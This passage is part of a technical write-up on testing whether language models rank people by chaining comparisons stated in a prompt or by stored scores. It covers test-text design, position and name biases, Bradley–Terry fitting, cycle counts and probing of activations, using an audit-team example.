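As the penalty weakens, every gap grows, but the difference between the end gaps and the middle ones levels off at about 0.69, so the gaps become closer to equal in proportion. The margin argument describes this limit, while the plots look like the result of a penalty strong enough to keep the gaps noticeably unequal. The calculation doesn't predict the exact size of the stretch, because weight decay acted on all the network's parameters, not just the scores.

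The four-person estimates in the previous section had wide end gaps for the same reason. If researchers found a line for the audit team with Ana far out at one end, her position could simply reflect that nobody in the message ranks above her, so it would not show that the model took her to be exceptionally careful.

### Orders in the weights and orders in the prompt

Both Singh's networks and Qwen2.5-1.5B learned their orders in training and stored them in their weights. When an order appears only in the prompt, a model may use a different method. Geerts and colleagues, in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained two-layer networks on orders of seven images of handwritten characters. When the order stayed the same throughout training, the network learned it from neighbouring pairs and could then compare the other pairs, more accurately when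 they were further apart.

In another version, the order changed with every example, and the network had to read it from a list of neighbouring pairs in its input. All the training questions were about pairs on the list, and the network learned to find the matching pair and copy its label. It did well on neighbours, but on other pairs it was no better than chance unless one item was at an end of the order. An end item ranks higher in all its comparisons or lower in all of them, so a network can answer these questions correctly without transitive inference.

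The network's design was not the obstacle, because it learned to answer questions about distant pairs when training included them, though without a distance effect. The researchers also trained a network first on linear regression, where it had to learn from examples how inputs determine a number. That network then handled distant pairs in new orders, showed the classic distance effect, and had no circuit for matching and copying. Regression encourages a network to give each item its own number, which is enough for transitive inference.

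A large language model's training text contains both kinds of task, so these results don't show which method it will use. Geerts and colleagues also tested seven language models on orders stated in the prompt, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. All but the smallest model answered better when told to imagine the items on a number line than when told to imagine them on a circle. The difference was larger when the stated order contradicted or scrambled what the models had already learned. This suggests that models can make some use of a linear arrangement when a prompt asks for one. But a circle misrepresents an order, so part of the difference may be because the circle instruction made the answers worse.

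### People's names in order of height

Russin and colleagues ran the most direct test of language models on orders of named people, using comparisons of height. They gave 22 openly available models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, a scrambled list of ten comparisons such as "Bob > Mike", and instructions explaining that ">" meant "is taller". Each model then had to judge whether a statement such as "Bob > Mary" was true. The eleven names were common English ones in a random order, so no knowledge about Bob or Mary could help.

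Some models did better near the ends of an order, so the researchers asked only about the middle seven people. They tested each pair with one true statement and one false one, so a model that always answered "true" would score 50%. For direct answers, they compared the probabilities of "true" and "false" immediately after the question, before the model could write any reasoning. A second set of new orders used invented cities and their populations. The familiar orders, for which the models saw no comparisons, covered the populations of countries, US states and cities, the areas of countries and the weights of animals.

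The study's main text reports opposite distance effects for familiar and new orders in 15 of 18 models, while its appendix reports a reverse effect on new orders in 15 of 22. The main text excludes four models that did no better than chance on familiar orders, and counts a model only if both effects appear in the trend in accuracy across all six distances. The appendix includes all 22 models and counts those that were less accurate on new orders at six places apart than at one. The two groups of 15 may not be the same models.

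The appendix count is a better guide to how common the reverse effect is, but the evidence it provides is not overwhelming. If the direction of the effect were a coin toss for each model, 15 or more of 22 would show a reverse effect about 7% of the time. Both counts also include neighbours, for which the prompt states the answer outright. Part of the fall may therefore come from the difference between reading an answer and inferring one, with little further decline as the chain gets longer.

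The models' written reasoning is more clearly consistent with chaining. When the researchers let the models reason before answering, they were more accurate on new orders. The amount of reasoning needed to get close to a model's best accuracy increased with distance in 18 of the 19 models for which the researchers could estimate this amount.

People showed a similar contrast. Forty volunteers learned, with feedback, which of seven pictured objects some fictional aliens preferred. When they later answered from memory, they were more accurate about objects further apart in the order. With new objects and all the clues on the screen, they were less accurate about objects further apart, and their response times rose from about 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 for the most distant pair. Response times for the new objects rose with distance for 39 of the 40 volunteers, but only 22 showed both accuracy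 trends.

To chain comparisons, a model first has to find the right sentence. Zhou (2026) investigated this in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* with lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear". When the question switched from Alice to Bob, the change in the model's activations depended on the fact's position in the list, not on the name. Zhou averaged this change over many lists and added it to the activations for a question about a new list of four facts. The answer moved to the intended fact in 84% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 54% for Gemma-3-4B and 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random changes of the same size almost never had this effect.

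These lists contained no rankings, so the result applies to looking up one statement, not to linking several. But it adds to the concern that a probe on the manager's message could pick up the order of mention instead of carefulness.

### When the text contradicts what a model knows

A model may have a stored order for some items and also be given statements it can chain together to infer one. To test what happens when the two conflict, Russin and colleagues gave models comparisons between familiar items that matched the real order, reversed it or scrambled it, and instructed them to rely only on those comparisons. Even so, in 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject (22 models and five subjects), direct answers were more accurate when the stated order matched the real one than when it was reversed. Models with more accurate stored orders tended to do worse on the reversed order.

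Accuracy on reversed orders rose with the length of the reasoning in 98 of the 110 combinations. By a stricter measure, 1,024 tokens of reasoning improved this accuracy by at least 10 percentage points in 89 combinations. The appendix also gives the figure 98 of 110 for a separate result, the number of combinations in which neighbours were still easier than the most distant pairs after 256 tokens of reasoning.

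Prior knowledge can also affect the reasoning itself. In one example, the comparisons in the prompt reversed the real order of US states by population, and the question was whether New York ranked above Alabama. Qwen2.5-32B built two correct chains from the comparisons, then joined them with "Texas > Kansas", which is true of the real populations but did not follow from the prompt. It wrongly concluded that New York ranked higher.

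People make similar mistakes. In another experiment, volunteers read scrambled statements about which animals were heavier. They judged neighbouring pairs correctly 95% of the time when the stated order agreed with reality and 76% when it didn't. For pairs further apart, accuracy was 83–87% and 56–61%, respectively.

A model has no prior knowledge of the manager's colleagues, but it may have expectations about their jobs. If these expectations work like knowledge of populations, then when a message says a trainee is more careful than a senior auditor, the model's direct answer could follow the job titles rather than the message. Russin and colleagues did not test this.

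### Disabling each method separately

Distance effects are indirect evidence, so Russin and colleagues also altered the activations of one model, Qwen3-32B. For countries, cities and US states, they found a rank direction in activation space, along which the items lay in order of population. They then removed each item's position along this direction wherever the prompt or the model's reasoning mentioned the item. The model's direct answers about the familiar order became less accurate, and for US states, the case they examined in detail, the distance effect largely disappeared. Its answers after step-by-step reasoning were as accurate as before.

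To disrupt chaining, the researchers disabled 32 of the model's 4,096 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They chose the heads that attended most to the relevant comparisons while the model reasoned. The model then became less accurate after reasoning, on reversed orders and on the people's heights, but its direct answers about familiar orders hardly changed. Removing a random direction or disabling random heads had little effect, so the damage depended on which direction or heads were targeted.

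However, the rank direction did not fully control the answers. In small networks the researchers trained themselves, flipping the direction reversed the answers. In Qwen3-32B, flipping it made direct answers less accurate but did not reverse them, and writing a different order into the activations shifted answers only slightly towards that order. Each result came from only about 90 questions.

The researchers looked for rank directions only among familiar places, which is the more important gap for the audit team. They tested the orders of people's heights after the model had reasoned, but did not check whether the model had formed a direction for those people's names while reading the prompt.

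### Whether newly described people get a score

Training does little to make a model store positions for Ana and Ben. In further experiments with small networks, Russin and colleagues varied how often each of 100 orders appeared in training. Networks that saw a few orders repeatedly stored them, while those that saw many different orders learned to chain comparisons. Storing several conflicting orders of the same items was also harder for networks than storing the same number of orders of separate items. First names are an extreme case of conflict, since Ana ranks above Ben in one text and below him in the next. A model could already have a stored score for a famous athlete, but it would have to work out scores for the manager's colleagues while reading.

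According to Russin and colleagues, placing everyone on a line isn't worth the effort for a single question, because it takes more steps than following one chain. A line can save steps when a task requires many comparisons. With five people, building the line takes four steps and each question then takes one, while chaining takes two steps per question on average. The two methods take the same number of steps for four questions, and the line takes fewer after that. Comparing all ten pairs for an audit plan would take 14 steps with a line and 20 with chaining. These counts are only a rough guide to transformers, which process many parts of a text in parallel, but they suggest that a score would be least useful in a test with one question per order.

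Some earlier studies did find the classic distance effect for orders given in a prompt. Russin and colleagues cite two from 2025, one by Wu and Deng and the other by Rane, Kirkman and colleagues. The second, *Position*, argues for testing language models with methods from research on animals. The classic effect would be evidence of a score only if nothing simpler could produce it. *Position* describes chimpanzees that chose the picture matching a sample more than 90% of the time. Further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules rather than the general idea of matching.

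For orders, a simple alternative explanation is that the model knows only which items are at the ends. Suppose it answers every question about an end item correctly and guesses on all other unstated pairs. In a chain of seven, two of the five pairs that are two places apart include an end item, so the model's accuracy on those pairs is 70%. Its accuracy rises to 75% at three places apart, 83% at four, and 100% at five or six. This looks like a classic distance effect, although the model has neither a score nor a chain. This explanation may or may not account for the earlier results, but it is a good reason to leave out the end items, as Russin and colleagues did.

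A reverse distance effect is evidence against a ready-made score because a reasonably precise score would make distant pairs the easiest. It is weaker evidence against an imprecise score. The table below shows why, using a version of the chaining model from the first table that falls back on a score, instead of a guess, when it runs out of steps. It compares a precise score (σ = 3) with an imprecise one (σ = 12). On its own, the imprecise score would be right 57% of the time for pairs two places apart and 69% for pairs six places apart.

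| Places apart | Chaining, then a guess | Chaining, then a weak score | Chaining, then a precise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

With a precise score, accuracy dips for pairs two places apart and then rises with distance, but with a weak score it keeps falling slightly. The model would then show a reverse distance effect even though it holds a score for everyone. Chaining also doesn't always produce a reverse effect. When Russin and colleagues trained small networks to write down each conclusion as they went, distant pairs took slightly fewer steps than close ones.

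Existing results suggest that most of the models tested order people like Ana and Ben by chaining comparisons, not by forming a precise score for each person. It is still unclear whether those models also form a weak score while reading. A weak score could matter when the manager asks for an audit plan, because that request doesn't prompt the model to work through the comparisons.

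## Writing the test texts and scoring the answers

A model can rank the members of a team correctly by linking comparisons across sentences, by comparing positions it has stored for each person, or by exploiting a quirk of the test. Carefully written test texts can rule out most of these quirks. The methods come from studies of ordering tasks, hiring decisions and language models used as judges, but few of these studies involve comparing people's traits.

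### The trait and the names

It helps to run the test twice, once for a neutral trait such as height and once for an evaluative one such as competence. Unlike height, competence is a matter of opinion. Names and job titles also create expectations about it, and a model may decline to judge it. If a model orders people correctly by height but not by competence in otherwise identical texts, it can follow the comparisons, and something about the trait causes the failure.

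Vocabulary alone may affect a model's answers. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave six models the same hidden orderings in different words. When the relation changed from front and behind to left and right, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93% to 71%, and Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81% to 86%. Each trait therefore needs several wordings, such as "competent", "capable" and "good at the job".

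Names in the test texts need to be balanced for gender and origin. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two CVs for a job, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the candidate with a woman's name 56.9% of the time. Labels meant to be neutral also affected the choice, with 12 of the 22 models favouring "Candidate A" over "Candidate B". Even names chosen to suggest a similar background can affect the result. In *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025), Claude 3 Haiku picked Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 64% of comparisons.

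Moving every name through every place in the order fixes this. With seven people, this takes seven texts, rotating the order each time so that the top name moves to the bottom. But someone who starts one place above a colleague stays above that colleague in six of the seven texts. Adding the reverse of each order makes 14 texts, in which each name holds each place twice and ranks above every other name half the time.

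Using invented names is a further check. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested whether 11 models could draw conclusions from two stated relationships, such as comparisons of age. The larger models still did so when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

### The basic text and its variants

A basic text might read:

> Dee is less careful than Ana. Ben is more careful than Gus. Eve is less careful than Cem. Fay is more careful than Ben. Ana is less careful than Gus. Dee is more careful than Cem.

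From most to least careful, the order is Fay, Ben, Gus, Ana, Dee, Cem, Eve. The text compares only neighbours, and neither the alphabet nor the order of mention reveals the ranking. Half of the sentences use "less", so the person who comes first in a sentence isn't always the more careful one. ("Less careful" is safer here than "more careless", which can suggest a level.)

Reversing the wording of sentences makes the task harder than shuffling their order. In Jiang and Zhai's texts about front and behind, shuffling the sentences changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Rewording every sentence in the opposite direction lowered accuracy by a further 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 11 points for GPT-5.

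Jiang and Zhai asked only about the people at the two ends of each order, and a model can place each of them by reading one sentence. Researchers can keep the end people in the text but leave them out of the accuracy score, as Russin and colleagues did. The five people in the middle form ten pairs, and the text states the order of only four.

Each variant changes one thing:

| Variant | Change to the text | What it tests |
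|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a stereotype | The people near the top are senior auditors and those near the bottom are trainees | Whether job titles help |
| Contradicts a stereotype | The job titles are the other way round | Whether job titles override the text |
| Unreliable speaker | The writer admits to guessing, without having seen anyone's work | Whether the model considers the source |
| No comparisons | The text says only that the seven people work in accounts | Preferences for names and positions |
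| User in the order | "I" replaces someone in the middle | Whether the model treats the user differently |

*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* used lists of objects whose stated order either matched or contradicted what models had already learned. The stereotype variants follow the same pattern.

When the writer is unreliable, researchers should ask the model both whom the writer called more careful and who is actually more careful. A reader can answer only the first question from the text. It matters that the writer was guessing, because if the writer were always wrong, a reader could infer that the opposite order was true.

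Replacing "Gus" with "I" makes Gus both the user and the person making the comparison, who may be modest or boastful. A third text can separate these two changes by quoting Gus as a third party: "Gus writes: 'Ben is more careful than I am.'" If a model treats this text like the original but treats the user's version differently, the difference comes from Gus being the user.

### Order, level and unprompted use

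Order questions ask both who is more careful, Ben or Dee, and who is less careful. A model that answers "Ben" to both questions is responding to the name rather than to the order. The wording also matters because a comparative word can bias the answer towards that word. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) gave six models 300 problems about quantities for two people, such as hours spent on a task. Adding "more", "less" or "equal" to the prompt made models wrongly choose that answer more often. With "equal", the rate of this error reached 94% for one model, although models rarely made it under neutral wording. Mentioning gender or race often increased the bias.

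Researchers should ask each question with only the two names as options, and again with "cannot tell" added. Some questions should concern people whom no comparison connects, so that "cannot tell" is sometimes the right answer. A forced choice produces a winner even when a model rates the options almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models' average scores for pairs of answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, but they still picked winners, often different ones on repeated trials. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) asked models to choose between two job candidates described by the same adjectives in a different order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined every time because the candidates did not differ, while ChatGPT declined only sometimes.

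Level questions are about whether Ana is careful, or how careful she is on a scale from 1 to 7. With the basic text, the only correct answer is "cannot tell". A model that always gives that answer would get every such question right, so the test also needs texts that settle the level. For example, adding that Ana is careful settles Gus's level but not Dee's. These questions work best with texts that have no job titles, since being a senior auditor is some evidence of carefulness.

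Asking about one trait at a time is also safer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model and quality, and in 58 of them the model's score on the quality depended on its position in a list of several.

The remaining questions are tasks that never mention the trait. One might be to divide up seven jobs, including signing off the accounts. Another should have little to do with carefulness, such as choosing who gives a speech at the office party. If the model picks people near the top of the order for both the accounts and the speech, it may be treating them as better in general rather than as more careful. The answers to each task should be compared with those given after the text without comparisons.

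References are harder to score because they are free text. One option is to remove the names and ask another model how the references for Ben and Cem differ, without saying what to look for. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) did something similar in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*. They planted known qualities, such as years of experience, in 200 cover letters and recovered all of them from the differences a model named between pairs of letters. If comparisons of carefulness affect the references, the model should name "careful" as a difference, in the right direction, more often than it does when the test text contains no such comparison.

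A model may show a smaller effect when it writes one reference at a time than when it has to choose between candidates. The models Rozado tested clearly favoured women's names when choosing between CVs, but when they rated CVs one at a time, the gap between men's and women's ratings was negligible. So similar references for Ben and Cem would not rule out a difference in the jobs they get.

### Running the questions

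Every question needs a new conversation. If the model's previous answer identified the more careful person, that answer may affect its audit plan even if carefulness otherwise wouldn't have.

Researchers also need to ask the questions both with and without written reasoning, because reasoning can hide how little a model gets from a text at first reading. On Jiang and Zhai's front-and-behind texts, GPT-5.4 was right 77% of the time without reasoning and 98% at the lowest reasoning setting. Reasoning also reduced the influence of comparative words in Shafiei and colleagues' study, but Rozado found no sign that reasoning models had less gender bias than others.

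A model may still reason when its reasoning setting is turned off. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) disabled reasoning in ten frontier models and asked for a one-character answer. Most of the models still generated hidden tokens, and four of them averaged between 156 and 512 per question. A test of direct answers should therefore record how many tokens the model produced.

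Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how firm its preference is, provided the model generates a new answer each time. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that the service relaying questions to the models had returned stored copies of earlier answers for 99.8% of repeated questions, which made the models look perfectly consistent.

The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's choices are, can also hide a preference. At temperature 0, a model gives its most probable answer nearly every time. Suppose it slightly favours Ana over Ben, but more strongly favours whichever name comes first. At temperature 0 it always picks the first name, so Ana and Ben tie if each comes first equally often. At temperature 1 it picks Ana a little more than half of the time. Yin and colleagues found this effect when three models chose paint colours. At temperature 0, the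 models picked the same position at least 98% of the time. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve combinations of model and colour quality showed a preference for one colour.

### How much the order of the names matters

The order of the options can strongly affect a model's choice. In Rozado's study, the models chose the first CV 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 favoured it. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models chose the better of two summaries of a news article. Depending on the model and the layout, swapping the summaries reversed the choice in 24% to 53% of pairs. The models tended to favour the summary next to the article, so the favoured position changed when the article moved. Adding an "equal" option and asking the models to reflect on each criterion reduced disagreement between the two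 orders by 44% to 65%.

The direction of the position effect can also depend on what the model is comparing. Yin and colleagues found that models favoured the first of two strong CVs but the second of two weak ones. A position effect estimated on texts that use "more careful" may therefore be wrong for texts that use "more careless".

The numbering of a rating scale can also affect the answers. When Wang and colleagues reversed the numbering of a five-point scale for film reviews, 8.5% to 19.5% of the ten models' answers changed in meaning.

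### Fitting scores and a position effect

A Bradley–Terry model can separate a preference for Ana from a preference for the first name by adding a position effect, β, to the gap between two people's scores. When the question is who is more careful, Ana or Ben:

P(Ana, named first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap + β)))

P(Ana, named second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap − β)))

Suppose the model picks Ana 80% of the time when her name comes first and 60% when it comes second. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives:

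gap + β = ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39

gap − β = ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41

The gap is half the sum, 0.90, and the position effect is half the difference, 0.49. Without any position effect, the model would pick Ana 71% of the time. If it rated two people equally, it would pick the one named first 62% of the time. With 100 independent answers in each order, both estimates have a standard error of about 0.16, so the 95% interval for the gap is about 0.6 to 1.2.

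Researchers can estimate the scores of all seven people together with a logistic regression that predicts whether the model picked the first name. Each person has a column that holds 1 when that person is named first, −1 when named second and 0 otherwise. The constant is the position effect. For questions worded "less careful", the 1 and −1 are swapped and the constant stays the same. Asking about every pair in both orders and both wordings takes 84 questions per text, or 1,176 for the 14 texts. Answers about the same text are not independent, so the margin of error should be calculated from differences between texts.

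If we ask each question in both orders, average the answers and leave out β, any position effect shrinks the gap, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *OSCAR*. For people with similar scores, the gap shrinks to about 1 − D² of its size, where D is the probability of picking the first of two equals minus the probability of picking the second. In the example, D is 0.24 and the average is 70%, which gives a gap of 0.85 instead of 0.90, a loss of only 6%. If the model picks the first of two equals 90% of the time, D is 0.8, and averaging leaves only 36% of the gap. One model in the study picked the first answer more than 99% of the time. Without β, a position effect that strong can make it look as if a model hardly distinguishes between people.

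If the model always ranks Ana above everyone else, her best-fitting score is infinite, as in the manager's chain. In such cases, *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports the order and uses the sizes of the scores only as a diagnostic.

The pattern of accuracy across pairs is more informative than a fitted gap about whether the language model stores a score, because a fitted gap could arise without one. If the language model ranks neighbours correctly 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts 99.7% accuracy for people two places apart. Accuracy below 95% on those pairs would contradict the fitted scores and suggest chaining.

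### Counting cycles

If a model's answers contain a cycle, they do not follow a single order. Three random answers form a cycle a quarter of the time, and seven people form 35 groups of three, so random answers produce 8.75 cycles on average. They produce three or fewer in 3.3% of cases.

There is no need to check each group. If w is the number of people a person beats, then:

cycles = 35 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

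When the answers follow one order, the seven people beat 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 others, and the formula gives zero. If the model reverses only the comparison between the most and least careful people, the numbers become 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which gives five cycles. Reversing the comparison between two neighbours gives none, because the answers still follow an order, though a wrong one. A low count therefore shows consistency rather than accuracy, and a model that always ranked people alphabetically would have no cycles.

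A model also produces fewer cycles if it places Fay and Eve correctly at the ends and guesses about everyone else. Only the ten groups of three among the middle five can then form cycles, and on average 2.5 of them do. Researchers should compare the count for the middle five with 2.5, not the count for all seven with 8.75.

Zarei and colleagues counted only groups in which the model chose the same winner in both orders for all three pairs, and found cycles in at most 1.7% of them. For some combinations of model and layout, fewer than 165 of 800 groups met this condition. The low rate shows that the model's stable choices were consistent with one another, but not that it could rank most of the summaries.

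### Comparing two people or rating one

Several studies favour comparisons over direct ratings when the aim is to rank items. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash predicted people's emotional ratings of news items. Comparing items in pairs improved agreement with the human ranking by up to 4 percentage points over rating each item alone. Anand measured how reliably one model judge could tell AI systems apart if it had unlimited test questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability was 0.80 to 0.93 for current judges using direct ratings, depending on the benchmark, and about 0.99 with comparisons. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when it was shown first than when it was shown second.

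Direct ratings work better when researchers average all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each, instead of using only the number the model writes. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had models rate political texts from 1 to 9. The written ratings clustered on a few numbers. For example, Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign advertisements a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Comparisons gave better results than the written ratings, but the weighted average generally worked as well as comparisons or better. Many commercial models do not provide all the probabilities needed to calculate it.

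Comparing texts is a poor way to assign them to levels. Wang and colleagues sorted texts into three or five levels of sentiment by having a small model, Qwen3-8B, compare each text with labelled examples. This was 9 percentage points less accurate than asking the model for the level directly, and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the comparisons was 20 points less accurate.

Comparisons are therefore the better test of ranking, but the audit team needs direct ratings to measure level. Each text in these studies contained something to rate, however. The basic text does not, so a rating of 6 out of 7 for Ana would be unwarranted even if it were perfectly stable.

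### How the test can mislead

Some flaws make a model look better at ordering people than it is, and others make it look worse:

| Flaw | Direction of the error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy includes the people at the ends | Ordering looks too good |
| The ranking follows the alphabet or the order of mention | Ordering looks too good |
| Each pair appears in only one order | With a pull towards the first name, gaps are too large when the higher person comes first and too small when second |
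| The fit averages both orders without a position effect | Gaps are too small |
| The model must choose a name | Preferences appear where the text supports none |
| Every level question has the answer "cannot tell" | A model that always declines looks well judged |
| Job titles match the stated order | Ordering looks too good |
| Job titles contradict the stated order | Ordering looks too poor |
| The count leaves out pairs with unstable answers | Cycles look too rare |
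| The service returns stored answers | Consistency looks too high |
| All answers are at temperature 0 | Weak preferences look absent or absolute |
| The model reasons when it should answer directly | First-reading knowledge of the order looks too good |
| An order question precedes the task in the same conversation | Unprompted use looks too common |
| The model writes references one at a time | Unprompted use may look too rare |

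## Looking for the score inside the model

A model may put all the middle people in the right order without having a score for any of them, so researchers also need to look at its activations. They can train a probe to predict each person's place in the order, then alter the activations to see whether the model's answers change accordingly. This requires a model with downloadable weights, or help from the company that runs it.

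### Which activations to record

Models process text from left to right, so the activations at a word can reflect only that word and the text before it. In the test text from the previous section, Eve appears once, at the start of "Eve is less careful than Cem". When the model processes her name, it hasn't yet processed any comparison involving her, so no probe could find her rank in the activations at that point.

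A closing sentence that names everyone again, such as "Gus, Eve, Ben, Fay, Cem, Ana and Dee share an office", helps because activations can then be recorded at each person's last mention, after the model has read all six comparisons. The names need a new random order in every text, since their order could otherwise reveal the ranking. Some names split into several tokens. Singh averaged the activations over a word's tokens, but using the last token, where the model has read the whole word, is also common.

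The alternative is to record the activations at the end of the prompt, which suits questions about one person. But if the prompt ends by asking about carefulness, the probe may find an answer that the model worked out only because it was asked. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B. For their "reading" probes, they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and recorded the activations at the end of it. For their "control" probes, they recorded the activations at the end of the user's own message. The reading probes were 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate, but the control probes were better at changing the model's responses. For the audit plan, the end of the manager's request is the better place to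 record, because the request doesn't mention carefulness.

Researchers usually choose a layer by training a probe at each one, picking the best on a set of validation texts, and reporting its accuracy on a separate test set. Several layers often tie, so Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, takes the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the best. Otherwise, the choice can change from one training run to the next. The layer where the probe is most accurate may also be the wrong one to alter. In a 12-layer model that Jiang trained to track how deeply brackets were nested, the probe did best at the last layer, but removing the probe's direction harmed the model's performance most four layers earlier.

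The simplest target for the probe is the rank that the text implies, from 3 for the top person in a chain of seven to −3 for the bottom one. Researchers can also use Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the model's answers, to test whether the activations encode the preferences in those answers, including the mistaken ones.

### What to keep out of the training texts

A probe can do well by memorising which words go with which labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. If Ana ranks high in most of the training texts, a probe may learn to recognise "Ana" rather than carefulness. The same could happen with a recurring character, such as an auditor with twenty years' experience. The test texts therefore need names and people absent from the training texts.

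They also need new orders. Two texts that state the same order in differently shuffled sentences are nearly duplicates, so both should go into training or both into testing. All seven people from one text should also be kept in the same split, since the ranks of six of them determine the seventh. Sion (2026) encountered a similar problem in *Before the Choice* when testing whether a model represents the options it doesn't choose. A probe that had identified the chosen option could reach the answer by elimination.

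New wording is just as important. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions that are supposed to show whether a model detects that it is being tested, and built 36 versions by changing only the wording around identical tasks. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction), while the similarity between different wordings was only 0.37. Across four sizes of one model, the correlation between size and the resulting score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording. More wordings would have helped, unlike more test items. For the audit team, this means training on several phrases, such as "more careful" and "makes fewer slips", and testing on a phrase left out of training.

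Researchers can check for leftover shortcuts by training a second probe on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines *selectivity* as the real probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of this control. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes for an object's colour had the right colour among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in six models, but control probes did as well or better because there were only about eight colours to guess. A stricter control shuffles labels only among cases in the same position, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did for steps in a chain of reasoning. For people, this would mean shuffling ranks only among those who appear, say, third in the closing sentence, so that the control keeps any information about rank that position provides.

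### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Even with all these precautions, a probe's score is hard to interpret on its own. Probes that predict a rank usually report R², the share of the variation in the ranks that the prediction accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Garg proposes comparing it with two reference points. The floor is the best R² that a chosen set of simple features of the text can achieve. The ceiling is the best R² that anyone could achieve from the whole text, and the headroom is the gap between them. A normalised score then gives the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

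U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 when a probe scores at the floor, which gives no evidence of anything beyond the simple features, and 1 when it scores at the ceiling.

Garg shows how much this can change a conclusion. Small transformers learned to combine the results of several studies, which required estimating how much the studies truly differed. When the data changed, the networks still extracted about the same share of the available information, with U at 0.78 before the change and 0.82 after it. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 because the data had become less informative, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. A probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which on its own would have suggested that the networks had lost the information.

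Researchers should choose the simple features before they see the probe's score. For people in a text, these would include the name, its alphabetical position, the order of mention and the number of mentions. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) fits several such predictors on the same data splits as the probe and uses the best score as the floor. If a better predictor exists, this floor is too low and U is too high. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a more demanding baseline, the same kind of probe trained on a much smaller model. The probe reached 72% on the small model and 87% on the large one, so much of the large model's result came from properties of the prompts that even a small model represents.

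### A chain of seven people

The test text ranks Fay, Ben, Gus, Ana, Dee, Cem and Eve, in that order. Suppose a probe predicts their ranks with an R² of 0.80. That looks like good evidence of a score, but counting how often the text places each person above someone, minus how often it places them below someone, already goes a long way:

| | Fay | Ben | Gus | Ana | Dee | Cem | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
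| Rank to predict | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Wins minus losses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Best prediction from the count | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Squared error | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The squared ranks add up to 28 and the squared errors to 10, so:

floor = 1 − 10/28 = 0.64

The text determines the whole order, so the ceiling is 1, and the probe's normalised score is:

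U = (0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.44

The probe has recovered only 44% of the headroom. The rest of its score could come from detecting that nobody ranks above Fay or below Eve. For a chain of n people, the count gives a floor of 6(n − 1) / (n(n + 1)). This floor is 0.90 for the manager's original chain of four, which leaves almost no headroom for a test, but falls to 0.27 for a chain of 20.

All five middle people have a count of zero, so the count predicts nothing about how they differ, and the floor is 0. The test should use these five, because an R² of 0.80 for them would mean much more than the same figure for all seven.

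It still wouldn't prove that the model has a score for each of them. Ben is next to Fay, and Cem is next to Eve. A feature that records whether someone is directly below the top person or directly above the bottom one identifies Ben and Cem but gives Gus, Ana and Dee the same value. Its R² among the middle five is still 0.80, and a model could compute it by linking two sentences. Garg recommends reporting several floors, each with more features than the last. Beating the count shows that the activations contain more than one sentence's worth of information, and beating the richer feature shows that they contain more than two sentences' worth. A longer chain makes this easier, because leaving out two people at each end of a chain of eleven, as Russin and colleagues did in their questions, brings both floors down to 0.

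The floor also depends on the target. If researchers replace the ranks with Bradley–Terry scores, computed from the text with a standard normal prior, the people at the ends have scores far from the rest, whose scores are close together. The simple count then predicts all seven scores with an R² of 0.97, so a probe could do equally well without distinguishing Ben from Cem.

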